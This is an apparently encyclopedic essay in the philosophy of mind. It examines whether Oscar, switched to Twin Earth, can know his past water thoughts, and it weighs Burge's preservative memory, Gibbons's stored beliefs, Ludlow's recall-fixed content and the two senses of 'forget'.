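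Cohabitation therefore has some independent support, at least for memories of particular events, but this doesn't refute the memory argument. Burge rejected displacement as a general model of switching cases, so it could still happen in unusual cases, and Boghossian needs only one such case. His opponents have to show either that displacement is impossible in a thinker who forgets nothing, or that losing the concept later would not show that Oscar lacked knowledge at the bus stop.

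## How does Burge's preservative memory answer the argument?

If Oscar has kept the concept of water, he can give his wife the correct answer on the morning of 1 June 2010, but he may not know that it is correct. His judgment at the bus stop was self-verifying only while he was making it, and he has not since found out which planet he was on, so Boghossian sees no way for him to know. Burge replies that memory can keep a thought available for later use, together with the thinker's warrant for it. Warrant is whatever makes a true belief a candidate for knowledge, whether or not the thinker can state it. Burge first developed the idea to explain how people know the conclusions of long proofs.

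### Relying on an earlier step of a proof

Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, starts with a remark by Descartes about long chains of deduction. Someone who reaches the end of one can know that the last link connects with the first, even though they cannot see all the links between at once and only remember having checked them one by one. Descartes thought this knowledge was certain if the deduction began from evident mathematical premises. Burge leaves certainty aside but agrees that such a person has demonstrated the conclusion and knows it a priori, meaning that their warrant does not come from observation.

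Take a short proof that the square of an odd number is always one more than a multiple of 8. (The square of 5, for instance, is 25, and 24 is a multiple of 8.)

1. Any odd number has the form 2k + 1, where k is a whole number.
2. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 4k(k + 1) + 1.
3. Either k or k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) is even.
4. Four times an even number is a multiple of 8, so 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8.
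5. From lines 2 and 4, the square is one more than a multiple of 8.

By the time a student reaches line 5 of a proof, she has stopped thinking about the algebra in line 2. She uses its result without deriving it again or looking for new evidence for it. A less confident student might argue that he remembers deriving line 2 a minute ago and rarely makes mistakes in algebra, so line 2 is probably right. This argument is reasonable, but its premises are about his own past and reliability, which he knows from experience. If he relies on it, his support for a conclusion about numbers is partly empirical. If everyone had to argue like this whenever a proof was too long to take in at once, hardly anybody would know much mathematics a priori.

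The first student is using preservative memory, which keeps an earlier thought's content and warrant available without adding new evidence. The second is using substantive memory, which provides information about past events and so evidence for beliefs about them. Burge later drew a finer distinction, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* illustrates. Remembering blowing out the candles at your fourteenth birthday party is experiential memory, because you remember it from your own point of view. Most people who remember that the United States repeatedly tried to assassinate Fidel Castro have only what Burge calls substantive content memory, because they weren't there. Both kinds provide information about the past. The first student may also have experiential memories of writing line 2, such as spilling coffee on the page, but her proof doesn't rely on them.

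Burge argues that nobody could reason over time without purely preservative memory. If memory did not preserve the warrant for an earlier step, the student would have to acquire that warrant again every time she used the step. She could not avoid this by arguing that she is reliable, because that argument also has several steps, and she would have to rely on her memory of the first ones to reach the last.

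She may even have forgotten how she established line 2. Burge allows for this because his notion of warrant includes what he calls entitlement, which a person can have without understanding it or having access to it. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, points out that a claim about steps within an argument does not by itself cover beliefs that people simply keep, without any reasoning in between. But in 1997 Burge accepted the wider claim, which covers those beliefs too. Oscar needs it because he has not spent ten years on a single train of thought.

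The 1993 paper also made a more ambitious claim, that people can have a purely a priori warrant for believing what someone tells them. Burge later decided this was a large mistake, because people have to perceive the words first, and the perception contributes some of the warrant. He reprinted the paper in 2013 with a postscript longer than the paper itself, according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Cognition through Understanding*. He kept preservative memory, which also has a role in his most developed account of self-knowledge, published in 2011.

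### Burge's answer to M3

Burge applied the idea to slow switching in his 1998 paper "Memory and Self-Knowledge". In passages that Kraay quotes, he says that preservative memory normally keeps the content of an earlier thought, and the thinker's commitment to that content, through a causal connection to the thought. When Oscar's bus stop thought comes back to him at his wife's question, he is remembering a thought about water, and "water" in his answer means water, so the answer is true. If memory has also preserved his warrant for the judgment he made in the rain, he knows in 2010 what he was thinking in 2000, and M3 is false.

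This reply does not dispute M1 or M2. Burge can agree with Boghossian that if Oscar knew at t1 and has forgotten nothing, he knows at t2. Boghossian infers from Oscar's ignorance in 2010 that he was ignorant in 2000, while Burge infers from Oscar's knowledge in 2000 that he still knows in 2010. M1 allows both inferences, so Burge needs an independent reason to think that Oscar could know in 2010. The proof gives him one, because the student knows that line 2 is true without a self-verifying judgment or an investigation of her past, and Boghossian assumed that Oscar would need one or the other.

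Boghossian might insist that M3 is true by stipulation, because the thinker he describes no longer knows what he was thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Burge could then reject M2, the premise that Oscar has forgotten nothing. If Oscar's memory has preserved his thought, he knows what he was thinking, and if it hasn't, his memory has failed and M2 is false. Burge could say the same about an Oscar who has lost the concept of water altogether, but this assumes that losing a concept in this way counts as forgetting, which some philosophers deny.

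### Why Oscar does not have to identify the old content

On Burge's account, Oscar uses an old thought again without examining it to see what it is about. He would learn as little from examining it as from examining one of Boghossian's coins. Similarly, the student reuses line 2 from memory without considering which equation it might be and ruling out the others.

Pronouns work in a similar way. Suppose a neighbour tells Oscar's wife that a man came to the door yesterday, and she asks whether he left a message. She has never seen the man and could not pick him out from a row of similar men, but her "he" still refers to him because it gets its reference from what the neighbour said. Oscar's memory likewise gets its content from his thought at the bus stop, whether or not he could tell that thought from a look-alike.

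Oscar still lacks comparative knowledge, so he cannot answer the visitor in the afternoon. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens, who introduced the notion of comparative knowledge, have argued that people do not generally have it, whether or not externalism is true. If Oscar did not have it at the bus stop, he has not lost it since. So Burge could consistently say in 1988 that a switched person might be unable to answer the visitor's question, and in 1998 that the same person's memory preserves what he knew.

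Many people will still find it odd that a man knows he was thinking that water is wet but cannot say whether he was thinking about water or twater. Goldberg has a principle that explains why. Someone who recognises more than one relevant interpretation of their words or beliefs, and has nothing to decide between them, does not know the content of what they said or believe. Oscar is in this position in the afternoon. Brueckner replied that such a person lacks only comparative knowledge, and Burge would presumably agree, but this is harder to accept once Oscar himself wonders which liquid he meant. In the morning he recognises only one interpretation, so Goldberg's principle does not apply to him. Burge's reply is therefore strongest before Oscar hears the news, which is also when Boghossian most needs M3.

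### Can Oscar still think the old thought on Twin Earth?

Ludlow objects that preservative memory would be useless to an externalist. He argues that even if some mechanism could preserve the content of a thought in memory indefinitely, the person could no longer have that thought, because, according to externalism, people's present environment determines the contents of their present thoughts.

Kraay answers that this begs the question. Burge and Gibbons are externalists, but their externalism requires only that a thought's content depend on some environment, not necessarily the one in which the person has the thought. For a memory, it can be the earlier environment. Nobody in the debate can accept Ludlow's principle without qualification, because Oscar still thinks about water on his first morning on Twin Earth, when he is surrounded by XYZ. His present surroundings therefore do not determine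 the content of all his thoughts, and Ludlow has to show that Oscar later loses the ability to think about water there.

Burge sees no reason why Oscar should lose his old concept. He regards concepts as abilities, and says that people do not generally lose abilities just by moving around and acquiring new ones, especially if they still have uses for the old ones and their memory is good. Oscar still has a use for his old concept whenever he talks about his life on Earth. But this is a claim about how people's minds work, and Kraay admits that Burge offers no scientific evidence for it. Ludlow offers none for his opposing claim that the old contents must fade. Evidence that people partly rebuild the past when they remember it bears on the dispute, but neither Burge nor Ludlow discusses it.

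Preservative memory is supposed to make reasoning possible, but Ludlow also objected that reasoning can go wrong when it mixes remembered thoughts about water with new ones about twater. Kraay replied that an argument can look sound without being sound. Burge's more specific answer defends Oscar's rationality but not his conclusion. He says that Oscar made a mistake of memory identification, not of reasoning, when he took an old content to be the same as a new one. In 1993 he had similarly said that when a proof fails because the person's memory has failed, the fault is in a background condition that reasoning depends on, so the person is not to blame. If someone secretly changed what "k" stood for halfway through the student's proof, line 5 might not follow from the lines above it, but nobody would call her illogical.

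### Gibbons's stored belief

Two years before Burge's reply, Gibbons reached the same conclusion about Oscar's memory with a different argument. When someone has a conscious thought, he argues, the thought causes a second-order belief that they are having it. This belief is usually not conscious, since people mostly attend to the world and not to their own minds. It inherits its content from the thought that caused it, so if Oscar thinks that water is wet, he comes to believe that he is thinking that water is wet.

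Gibbons compares this with the way people's actions inherit a purpose. A man walking around his kitchen may be looking for water. His steps don't represent water, and there may be none in the house, but the beliefs and desires making him walk around are enough for him to count as looking for it. However, a cause can pass on only what it has. Oscar's thought contains the concepts of water and wetness, which the second-order belief can inherit, but not the concept of believing or of wanting. Gibbons's account therefore doesn't explain how Oscar knows whether he believes that water is wet or merely hopes so.

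Burge thinks that a self-verifying judgment contains the thought it is about, whereas Gibbons thinks that the thought causes the belief about it. This difference matters for memory because an effect can outlast its cause, but one thought can contain another only while both are going on. On Gibbons's view, the belief Oscar formed about his thought at the bus stop stays in his memory, and he expresses that same belief when he answers his wife ten years later. Gibbons sees no reason to think that its content has changed, since moving to Twin Earth has not deprived Oscar of any concepts.

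This holds only if Oscar's answer comes from a stored belief. You may have your date of birth stored but not the season, which you work out from the date so quickly that you don't notice. Gibbons imagines himself on Twin Earth, seeing some twater with a purplish glint and saying that he was wrong last year to think that water never has a purplish glint. If this report of last year's thought comes from a stored belief, it is about water and he knows it. But he might have unconsciously inferred it from a belief that he is thinking about the same thing now as he was then, in which case the report may be about twater, and false. He could not tell by introspection which had happened.

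So whether Oscar knows what he was thinking depends partly on the history of his belief, which he cannot inspect. Gibbons accepts this because he holds that warrant depends heavily on how a belief came about. Boghossian would not, as his example of Sam the clairvoyant showed. But Sam's belief went against every news report, whereas Oscar has no reason to distrust his memory in the morning and would be unreasonable to do so. Even someone who agrees with Boghossian about Sam could therefore accept that Oscar's belief is justified.

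Boghossian also compared Oscar in the morning to a man with a dime in a place full of counterfeits. Gibbons discusses a similar case in which you see a duck on a pond with decoys nearby. If the decoys are so lifelike that they would have fooled you, you don't know that you are looking at a duck. If they are crude enough that you would have recognised them, you do know, even if you have never considered that the duck might be a decoy. Gibbons thinks that knowing one's present thoughts is like the case with crude decoys. If Oscar had been thinking about twater, he would have believed that he was thinking about twater, so it is no accident that he is right.

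Gibbons makes this point about present thoughts, but it also applies to remembered ones. If Oscar had been thinking about twater at the bus stop, he would have stored a belief about a twater thought, and his answer to his wife would have expressed that belief. By contrast, the man with the coin would have gone on believing that he had a dime even if the coin had been a fake. This is probably the best reply to the claim that the mere possibility of a twater thought prevents Oscar from knowing, provided that his memory works as Gibbons says.

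### What preservative memory requires

Gibbons admits that he cannot say exactly what kind of causation lets one state inherit its content from another. Not every causal connection is enough. Suppose Oscar had written "water is wet" in a diary at the bus stop, forgotten about it, and found the diary on Twin Earth ten years later. His old thought would help cause his new belief about what he had been thinking. But if he read the sentence as he would read anything written on Twin Earth, he would take it to be about twater.

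Neither Burge nor Gibbons gives a list of conditions for preservative memory. The following five are a reconstruction from what they say about it.

1. The person actually had the thought at t1.
2. Having it caused a state that has remained in the person's memory until t2.
3. The stored state gets its content from that causal connection, and not from a fresh interpretation of remembered words or images.
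4. The person can still use the concepts that the content involves.
5. The person's original judgment had warrant, and the person has kept that warrant.

If Burge is right, Oscar meets all five conditions in the morning. When he reads his diary, he fails to meet the second and third. None of the conditions requires him to know that he meets it, or to be able to tell the content of his thought from one that seems the same to him.

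Dokic (2001) supports the requirement that the state remain in memory, although *Is Memory Purely Preservative?* is about memory for facts in general, not switching. Dokic argues that remembering a fact requires a continuous link, carried by some belief, back to the state in which the person first acquired the information. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue still has the information but has temporary trouble retrieving it, whereas someone who completely forgets the name and relearns it has a new memory with the same content. Dokic also observes that a memory of a fact need not include where it came from. A woman may know that she broke her leg as a child without knowing whether she remembers this from the time or heard it from her parents. So people who have never been moved between planets can also be ignorant of a belief's history, as Oscar is.

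The list separates content from warrant because a person can keep one without the other. In another of Dokic's examples, someone sees a book on a table but takes it for a hologram, and so does not believe that there is a book there. They keep the information, but they do not know that there was a book until they learn that it was not a hologram. So even if the content of Oscar's thought survived the switch, his knowledge may not have.

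McGrath questions whether memory preserves warrant in the way Burge describes. Suppose your six-year-old son tells you that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War, and you believe him although you have good reason to doubt him. Years later you have forgotten where you heard it and have found no other evidence either way. If memory simply preserves whatever warrant a belief had when you formed it, you ought to give this one up. But from your present perspective, the belief is no worse than most of what you remember about ancient history, and it would be strange to drop it and keep the rest. McGrath concludes that whether it is rational to keep a belief depends on the person's present perspective.

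This is a good objection to the view that a belief which began badly must remain irrational. It is weaker against Burge's reply, because the Hannibal belief is false and was never knowledge, whereas Burge takes Oscar's belief about his own thought to have been knowledge from the start. Burge needs to claim only that a belief that began well stays warranted until there is reason to doubt it. Oscar has no such reason in the morning, but once he has heard the visitor's news, he may lose his warrant even if his memory has preserved the content of the thought exactly.

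## Could a memory's content be set when it is recalled?

Burge's reply works only if the content of Oscar's thought at the bus stop survives ten years among twater drinkers. Several externalists have denied that it does. Peter Ludlow argued between 1995 and 1999 that a person's surroundings at the time of recall determine what a memory is about, and Michael Tye and Sven Bernecker defended this view in 1998. On their account, memories have recall-fixed content. Burge thinks they have origin-fixed content, which comes from the original thought and stays the same. Much of the literature calls Ludlow's view presentist externalism and Burge's pastist externalism. If Ludlow is right, Oscar's memory on the morning of 1 June 2010 is about twater, although it goes back to a thought about water. He has therefore lost the knowledge he had at the bus stop, and this could happen without his forgetting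 anything.

### From present thoughts to memories

As Kraay sets it out, Ludlow's argument is that after a slow switch, a person's current surroundings determine the content of their thoughts. Memories have content too, so current surroundings also determine what memories are about. On this view, Oscar has forgotten nothing, but he no longer knows what he knew at t1, so M1 is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Putnam's thought experiment seems to work for memories too. Suppose Oscar and his double each remember a childhood swim, with the same picture in mind. If neither has ever left his home planet, Oscar remembers swimming in water and his double remembers swimming in twater. This makes it plausible that a memory's content depends on some environment, but it doesn't show whether that is the environment where the memory was formed or the one where it is recalled, because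 each man remembers the swim on the planet where he swam. To choose between the two views, we have to consider someone who has moved from one planet to the other, and externalists disagree about that case.

Tye also argues that if someone asked Oscar in 2010 what he meant by "water", he would point to samples of twater, since there is no water around. De Sá Pereira (2016), in *A Defense of Presentist Externalism*, points out that the Twin Earth experts would do the same. People defer to experts about what such words mean, as Burge's arthritis patient deferred to his doctor. De Sá Pereira doubts that Oscar could defer to the experts around him and still keep a memory about water.

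But people don't always defer to the people around them. Suppose an American who has lived in Britain for decades says she hated endive as a child. If she learned that the British use the word differently, she would probably defer to American greengrocers, not British ones, about which vegetable she had hated.

### Does a switch make true memories false?

If the content of Oscar's memory is set when he recalls it, his answer to his wife is false, although the same words would have been true while he was still on Earth. Hofmann raised this objection in a 1995 manuscript that Kraay quotes, and concluded that Ludlow had turned memory into "an empty, absurd faculty", since it could no longer bring back the thoughts people once had. Anthony Brueckner made the same point about a thought that chicory is bitter. The problem also affects memories of events. If Oscar remembers skating on a frozen pond,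 he now remembers skating on frozen twater, which never happened.

Ludlow replied that no single memory goes from true to false, because a memory with a different content is a different memory, which replaces the old one. This reply doesn't help much if the new memory is false from the start.

Ludlow also claimed that the new memories are as reliable as the old. Suppose someone learns that water is wet, recalls this before the switch, and recalls after the switch that twater is wet. Ludlow found it hard to see why the second recollection should be less reliable than the first. Kraay points out that the memory argument is about thoughts about thoughts, which this example lacks, and rewrites it to include them. On Earth, Oscar thinks that he is thinking that water is wet. If he recalls this a year later on Earth, he correctly recalls having thought that water is wet, but if he recalls it on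 Twin Earth, he mistakenly recalls having thought that twater is wet. The memory in Ludlow's version seems reliable after the switch only because twater is also wet.

Ludlow's more interesting reply is that Hofmann has misunderstood what memory is for. He says memory should give people information about the past in terms that suit their present conditions, and need not record old contents. Bernecker said nearly the same in 1998. Someone who learned on Earth that people can drown in water will believe on Twin Earth that people can drown in twater, which is a good belief to have there. Kraay answers that a thought about twater is not about the earlier episode in any sense, since it involves neither the old concept nor the old liquid. By 1999 Ludlow had conceded that a switched person who remembers falling into twater on Earth has a belief that is "literally false", though he still thought such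 beliefs useful.

Oscar's memories are useful, but this is weak evidence that their content has shifted. He takes water and twater to be the same stuff, so he would keep his head above twater even if all his memories of nearly drowning were about water. Ludlow and Bernecker both argued that memories with unchanging contents would have had no survival value, and this evolutionary argument has the same problem. De Sá Pereira, who shares their view of memory content, rejects the argument and gives the example of an elephant matriarch who has to remember where to find H2O in a drought. Survival seems to favour neither view, because origin-fixed and recall-fixed accounts assign different contents to the same brain state, and the elephant walks to the same waterhole on either account.

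### M1 or M3?

Ludlow meant to refute M1, because he thought earlier attacks on M3 had failed. But in 1995 he also held that memories after a switch are a source of knowledge about thoughts before it. Brueckner noticed that these claims conflict. If Oscar remembers in 2010 what he was thinking in 2000, then presumably he knows it, so M3 is false and nothing is wrong with M1.

Conceding that such memories are false removes the inconsistency. M3 is now true, because Oscar can no longer think the correct answer to his wife's question. M1 is false, because he once knew the answer and has lost it without forgetting. (Brueckner would call this forgetting and reject M2 instead.) Kraay accepts that the concession answers Boghossian effectively. Oscar did know what he was thinking at the bus stop, which is what Burge set out to defend. But Kraay objects that no switched person who has lost a concept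 could then remember anything that involved it.

This problem is more serious for Ludlow than for most externalists, because he has argued that slow switches are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the word "pragmatism" among the examples in this debate, because it stands for slightly different theses in different philosophical circles. If Ludlow is right about both switching and memory, a philosopher who changes departments may gradually come to have false memories of what she used to think about pragmatism.

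### Water with gin

To support the view that a memory's content is set when it is recalled, Tye uses a sentence that Oscar might say after years on Twin Earth: "Water is all I drink now; years ago I drank water with gin." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reading of it in three steps.

1. The first "water" is about twater, because Oscar is talking about what he drinks now.
2. The second "water" has the same content as the first, because he is comparing his habits then and now.
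3. So the second "water" is about twater, although it expresses a memory of Earth.

Heal reverses the argument. The second "water" is about water, because Oscar is remembering what he drank on Earth. The first has the same content as the second, so it is also about water, even though Oscar is talking about what he drinks on Twin Earth. Both arguments are valid, and each begins with a premise that an externalist would find natural on its own. Heal thinks either reading may be better, depending on the interpreter's purposes.

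Neither reading makes the whole sentence true. Tye's reading makes Oscar right about what he drinks now but wrong about what he drank with gin, since that was H2O. Heal's makes him right about what he drank with gin but wrong about what he drinks now, since he hasn't drunk H2O for years. This is an odd result, because Oscar has only said that he gave up gin.

Tye, and Heal in her mirror-image argument, both assume that "water" has one content throughout. Someone who accepts cohabitation can instead say that Oscar means twater the first time and water the second. Both halves of his statement are then true, but he is no longer comparing the same liquid with and without gin. The merged concept from the earlier list of accounts does better, because if "water" means water or twater both times, both halves are true and the comparison is preserved. It also fits Heal's view that a switched person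 confuses two kinds of liquid. But Oscar's answer to his wife would still be false.

### A later defence of recall-fixed content

The view has lost support since the 1990s. De Sá Pereira revives it mainly because it can answer both the memory argument and Boghossian's later argument about Peter, the switched thinker who seems to commit a fallacy he could not discover by reflection. In another version of that argument, Peter remembers that Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo. He believes that the singer he heard yesterday, on Twin Earth, was Pavarotti, and concludes that the singer he heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo. If the memory has origin-fixed content, "Pavarotti" refers to two men and the argument is invalid. If it has recall-fixed content, the name refers to Pavarotti's twin throughout. The argument is then valid, and Peter's only mistake is factual, because the twin was not the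 one who swam in the lake.

This is an advantage for anyone who thinks a rational person must be able to tell by reflection whether their own arguments are valid. The advantage is smaller for anyone satisfied with Burge's answer, which also attributes Peter's mistake to his memory rather than his reasoning. On both accounts, Peter has a false belief that he cannot correct by thinking harder.

De Sá Pereira also appeals to the philosopher David Kaplan's principle that we should evaluate an argument's premises and conclusion in a single context. If someone reasons at two o'clock that it is raining, so they will stay at home, the rain stopping at six doesn't make the argument any worse. Peter reasons on Twin Earth, so de Sá Pereira concludes that every "Pavarotti" in Peter's argument refers to the Pavarotti there. But keeping the context constant guarantees a single reference only if the context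 alone determines what the name refers to. Burge thinks that the memory behind a word also affects its reference, and Gibbons's example of the Vinnies suggests that one person can use the same name for two people in one evening.

De Sá Pereira's last argument comes from his own childhood. Like most people in his homeland, he believed that the "ounce" was a single species, a big yellow cat with black spots. He once followed the tracks of a big cat into the forest, and later learned that they belonged to a "brown ounce". At college he found out that there is no such species, and that people use the word for both jaguars and pumas. Years later he pointed to a jaguar in a zoo and told his son that he had once followed the footprints of that animal, except that it was brown. The animal he had followed was a puma. He takes this to be a false memory that his new surroundings produced, although he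 had forgotten nothing.

Someone who thinks a memory's content is fixed by its origin can easily explain this story. The person who pointed at the jaguar remembered the tracks correctly but misidentified the animal that made them. People make mistakes like this without any change in their concepts.

### Ludlow and Bernecker change their minds

Bernecker later thought it absurd that a memory's truth should depend on the present or the future instead of the past. De Sá Pereira replies that this would be absurd only if the truth of the original thought depended on the present or the future. Oscar's thought in 2000 was true then and stays true, whatever happens to his memory of it.

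Ludlow gave up this safeguard. In a 1999 book, which Kraay discusses, he suggested that a thought might have different contents at different times. Oscar's thought at the bus stop would then have been about water when considered from 2000 and about twater when considered from 2010. Ludlow claimed that Boghossian had tacitly assumed that a thought has the same content at t2 as at t1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by the time of *What was I thinking?* (2004) Ludlow regarded a memory as extended in time, with stages that have different contents.

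This would presumably make Oscar's answer to his wife correct, because the thought he is reporting has shifted along with his report. But then there is no single answer to what he thought in the rain on 1 June 2000. Kraay objects that externalists let words, but not thoughts, change their content over time. For them, a thought about water and a thought about twater are different thoughts.

Bernecker, by contrast, agreed with Burge in his 2010 book on memory that the original environment sets a memory's content and that later moves leave the stored content unchanged. But de Sá Pereira reports that Bernecker kept the displacement account of concepts, and so concluded that Oscar loses the memory anyway. Bernecker calls this wide forgetting, a failure of memory due to a change in the person's surroundings, as opposed to narrow forgetting, in which the brain loses information. Oscar can still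 answer his wife, but on this view his answer is hardly a memory. Bernecker requires a memory's content to be similar to that of the original thought, and explains similarity in terms of entailment. The fact that Oscar thought that water was wet does not entail that he thought that twater was wet.

Bernecker uses wide forgetting to give his own answer to Boghossian. M1 is plausible only if "forgets nothing" rules out both wide and narrow forgetting, but Boghossian is entitled to stipulate M2 only if the phrase rules out just narrow forgetting. No single sense of "forget" therefore makes both premises true. Bernecker also denies that remembering something requires knowing it, which gives him a separate reason to reject M1.

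Goldberg argued in a 2011 symposium on the book that Bernecker had not shown that an unnoticed switch could cause memory losses of this kind. Bernecker answered him and two other critics in *Further Thoughts on Memory* (2011). The view that a memory's content is fixed at its origin does not by itself imply any loss, since Burge accepts it and thinks that Oscar remembers perfectly well. The loss comes from displacement, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of Bernecker's view. If a state in Oscar's memory is still about water in 2010, and that state causes his answer to his wife, it is hard to see why the answer would not be about water too.

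## Can someone lose knowledge without forgetting anything?

Suppose Burge is wrong about memory, and on the morning of 1 June 2010 Oscar no longer knows what he was thinking at the bus stop. To conclude that Oscar never knew, Boghossian still needs M1, that someone who forgets nothing still knows what they knew before, and M2, that Oscar has forgotten nothing. Several critics accept M3 but attack these two premises.

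### A county full of fake barns

The witness who hears about the street lamps may lose her knowledge of the car's colour because she learns something. People can apparently also lose knowledge without learning anything. In an example that Alvin Goldman made famous in 1976, a man called Henry drives past a real barn in a county where, unknown to him, there are also dozens of barn fronts with nothing behind them. He believes that he is looking at a barn, and he is right. But he would have believed the same about any of the fakes, so many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn.

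To test M1, we need a case in which Henry knows something at first but not later. Suppose he lives opposite a barn in an ordinary county and knows it is there. While he sleeps, a film company fills the county with fake barns but leaves the real one standing. In the morning he looks out and thinks, correctly, that there is a barn across the road. If the fakes prevent knowledge in Goldman's example, they do so here too. Henry has forgotten nothing, so M1 is false as a general principle.

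Oscar's belief, unlike Henry's, is about the past. Henry still knows that there was a barn across the road yesterday, and nothing that happens on Twin Earth can change what Oscar thought at the bus stop. But later events can also endanger knowledge of the past. After ten years among the fakes, Henry may vividly remember a barn but be unable to tell whether he saw it before the film company came, and he could easily be remembering a fake. Oscar may be in a similar position by 2010, since most of the "water" thoughts he remembers are about twater. If that is why he doesn't know, Boghossian can't infer anything about what Oscar knew in 2000, because Oscar hadn't been switched yet and had no twater thoughts to confuse with the one he was having.

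### Chicory lost and regained

Brueckner (1997), in *Externalism and memory*, argues against M1 using a case in which a thinker moves more than once. In Kraay's description, someone thinks at t1 that chicory is bitter, and then a slow switch replaces their concept of chicory with the concept of twicory, chicory's Twin Earth look-alike. A later switch gives them the old concept back. They now say they remember thinking at t1 that chicory is bitter. The claim is true, and the earlier thought helped cause it, so Brueckner counts it as a memory.

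He denies that it is knowledge. If the thinker doesn't suspect they have moved, their belief is justified, but they could too easily have been on the other planet, where the same words would have expressed something false. If they have learned about the switches but don't know which planet they are on now, the belief isn't even justified. Either way, they remember something they once knew but no longer know.

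Kraay objects that this makes memory depend on luck. While the thinker was on Twin Earth, they could not remember the thought, and they can remember it now only because someone happened to bring them back. He doubts that Brueckner can distinguish such a memory from a statement about the past that happens to be true. Brueckner concedes that the causal link is unusual and may not be good enough for memory.

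The case resembles Dokic's example of someone who completely forgets a name and relearns it, and so has a new memory with an old content, except that the traveller did not have to relearn anything. The same state has been in their brain throughout, and only its content has changed and changed back. It is unclear whether that counts as remembering, so Brueckner's example is a weaker objection to M1 than Henry's barn.

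### Thoughts that a person can no longer think

A person who knew something and no longer does must have changed in some way. Gibbons points out that people can lose knowledge through a change in their concepts, as well as by forgetting or hearing misleading news, because they can't know something they can no longer think.

On the displacement account, this happens as Oscar gets used to Twin Earth. On the cohabitation account, it happens only in the afternoon, when the visitor's news leaves him with two new concepts. To explain why, Gibbons imagines someone who believes on Monday that water never comes in bottles and then sees bottled water on Tuesday. Usually she would change her mind and keep her concept. But she might instead decide that "water" is ambiguous and that the stuff in the bottle is something else. What she learns about it would then not count against Monday's belief, so Gibbons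 says that she has acquired a second concept. Oscar is in much the same position after the news. The visitor asks whether he was thinking about water or twater in 2000. Gibbons thinks the right answer is "neither", because Oscar did not draw that distinction then.

This seems too strong. A birdwatcher who learns that some of the birds she called willow warblers were chiffchaffs can still tell a friend what she used to believe about them. Gibbons could reply that she is only describing her old thoughts and can no longer think them. But if a description is enough for her to know what she thought, it should be enough for Oscar too.

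Gibbons reassures people who have never left Earth that, on the cohabitation account, they would lose knowledge of their past thoughts only if they came to believe that someone had switched them. They know their present thoughts, so they know that they don't believe this.

Faria (2021), in *Time, Thought, and Vulnerability*, looks for conceptual loss in ordinary life. He borrows Ian Hacking's example of a soldier who deserted in the First World War and was later described as a victim of post-traumatic stress disorder. If this description replaces the one the soldier had in mind when he acted, his desertion loses its moral and political meaning, even for him. Faria thinks it would be a mistake to call this forgetting. The example would be valuable because it doesn't depend on a Twin Earth scenario, but the soldier may simply have changed his mind about why he ran, which wouldn't require him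 to have lost the ability to think what he thought in 1917.

### Remembering without knowing

Bernecker (2010), in *Précis of memory*, holds that memory is logically independent of knowledge. If so, a person might remember everything they once knew and still not know all of it. A well-known case from a 1966 paper by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher suggests how someone could remember something without knowing it. A painter sets out to paint an imaginary farmyard, and his parents recognise it as a place he saw once as a child. He seems to be remembering the farmyard, but he doesn't know that he saw it because he doesn't believe he did.

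Many philosophers still hold that remembering that something is so requires knowing that it is so. Andrew Moon defends this principle against Bernecker in *Remembering Entails Knowing*. He notes that rejecting it would also mean rejecting Timothy Williamson's view of knowledge, on which anyone who sees or remembers that something is true thereby knows it. Defenders of the principle can say that the painter remembers a scene but does not remember *that* he saw one. M1 concerns facts that people know, so the painter's case does not clearly refute it.

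But Moon's principle does not help Boghossian much. Boghossian's platitude was that someone who *remembers* everything they knew still knows it. This is true if remembering a fact entails knowing it, but then Boghossian cannot stipulate that Oscar remembers everything he knew without stipulating that Oscar still knows it. He instead stipulates that Oscar has *forgotten* nothing, which is how M1 and M2 put it. He therefore needs to assume that people remember whatever they have not forgotten.

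### Does a change of content count as forgetting?

Brueckner's other objection is to M2. He accepts displacement, so he thinks a switched person who reports the old thought applies the wrong concept to it and no longer has the right one. He regards this as a failure to remember, and concludes that Boghossian had no right to stipulate that no such failure has occurred. Tye argued against M2 in the same way.

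In an endnote, Brueckner allows that failing to remember something may not be quite the same as forgetting it. Forgetting may imply that a person can no longer answer questions about the matter confidently and correctly. A person who doesn't remember a party they attended can still answer such questions if a friend has just told them all about it, so perhaps they haven't forgotten it. Kraay finds this implausible because, unless the friend's story has revived the memory, the person has forgotten the party, however well they can now talk about it.

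Kraay thinks forgetting is only one kind of memory failure. After a botched lobotomy, nobody would say the patient had merely forgotten most of what they knew. He adds that people tend to blame someone for forgetting, but not for a memory failure the person couldn't control. He considers losing a concept in a slow switch a clear case of memory failure without forgetting, and concludes that M2 is true.

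The point about blame is doubtful, since nobody blames people with dementia for forgetting their children's names. The lobotomy is more persuasive, but if Kraay is right about it, it defends M2 by giving a counterexample to M1, because the patient has not forgotten what they knew before the operation and doesn't know it now. Kraay notices that Brueckner could redirect his objection in this way, and answers as he answered Ludlow, by pointing to the memories that switched people would lose. That loss is a problem for externalists, but it does not make M1 true.

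Ordinary usage probably won't settle which of the two premises to reject. Frise writes in *Forgetting* that neither philosophers nor psychologists have made much effort to say what forgetting is.

### Two senses of "forget"

Nagasawa (2005), in *Externalism and the memory argument*, concludes that the argument equivocates on "forgetting". Bernecker's contrast between narrow and wide forgetting supports a similar charge. The problem is easiest to see if we write out the argument twice, first with the narrowest possible sense of "forget" and then with the broadest.

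In the narrowest sense, to forget something is to lose the stored information:

- If S has lost no stored information, S knows at t2 what S knew at t1.
- S has lost no stored information.
- S does not know at t2 what S was thinking at t1.
- So S did not know it at t1.

Boghossian can stipulate the second line, since he can suppose that Oscar's brain works as well as he likes. But the first line is false. Henry has lost no stored information about the barn, and on the displacement account Oscar may have lost none about the bus stop.

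In the broadest sense, to forget something is to stop knowing it, for whatever reason:

- If S has not stopped knowing anything, S knows at t2 what S knew at t1.
- S has not stopped knowing anything.
- S does not know at t2 what S was thinking at t1.
- So S did not know it at t1.

Nobody could deny the first line, but the second assumes what Boghossian wants to prove. Given that Oscar doesn't know in 2010, saying that he has not *stopped* knowing is just saying that he never knew. Anyone who thinks Oscar knew at the bus stop will reject the stipulation.

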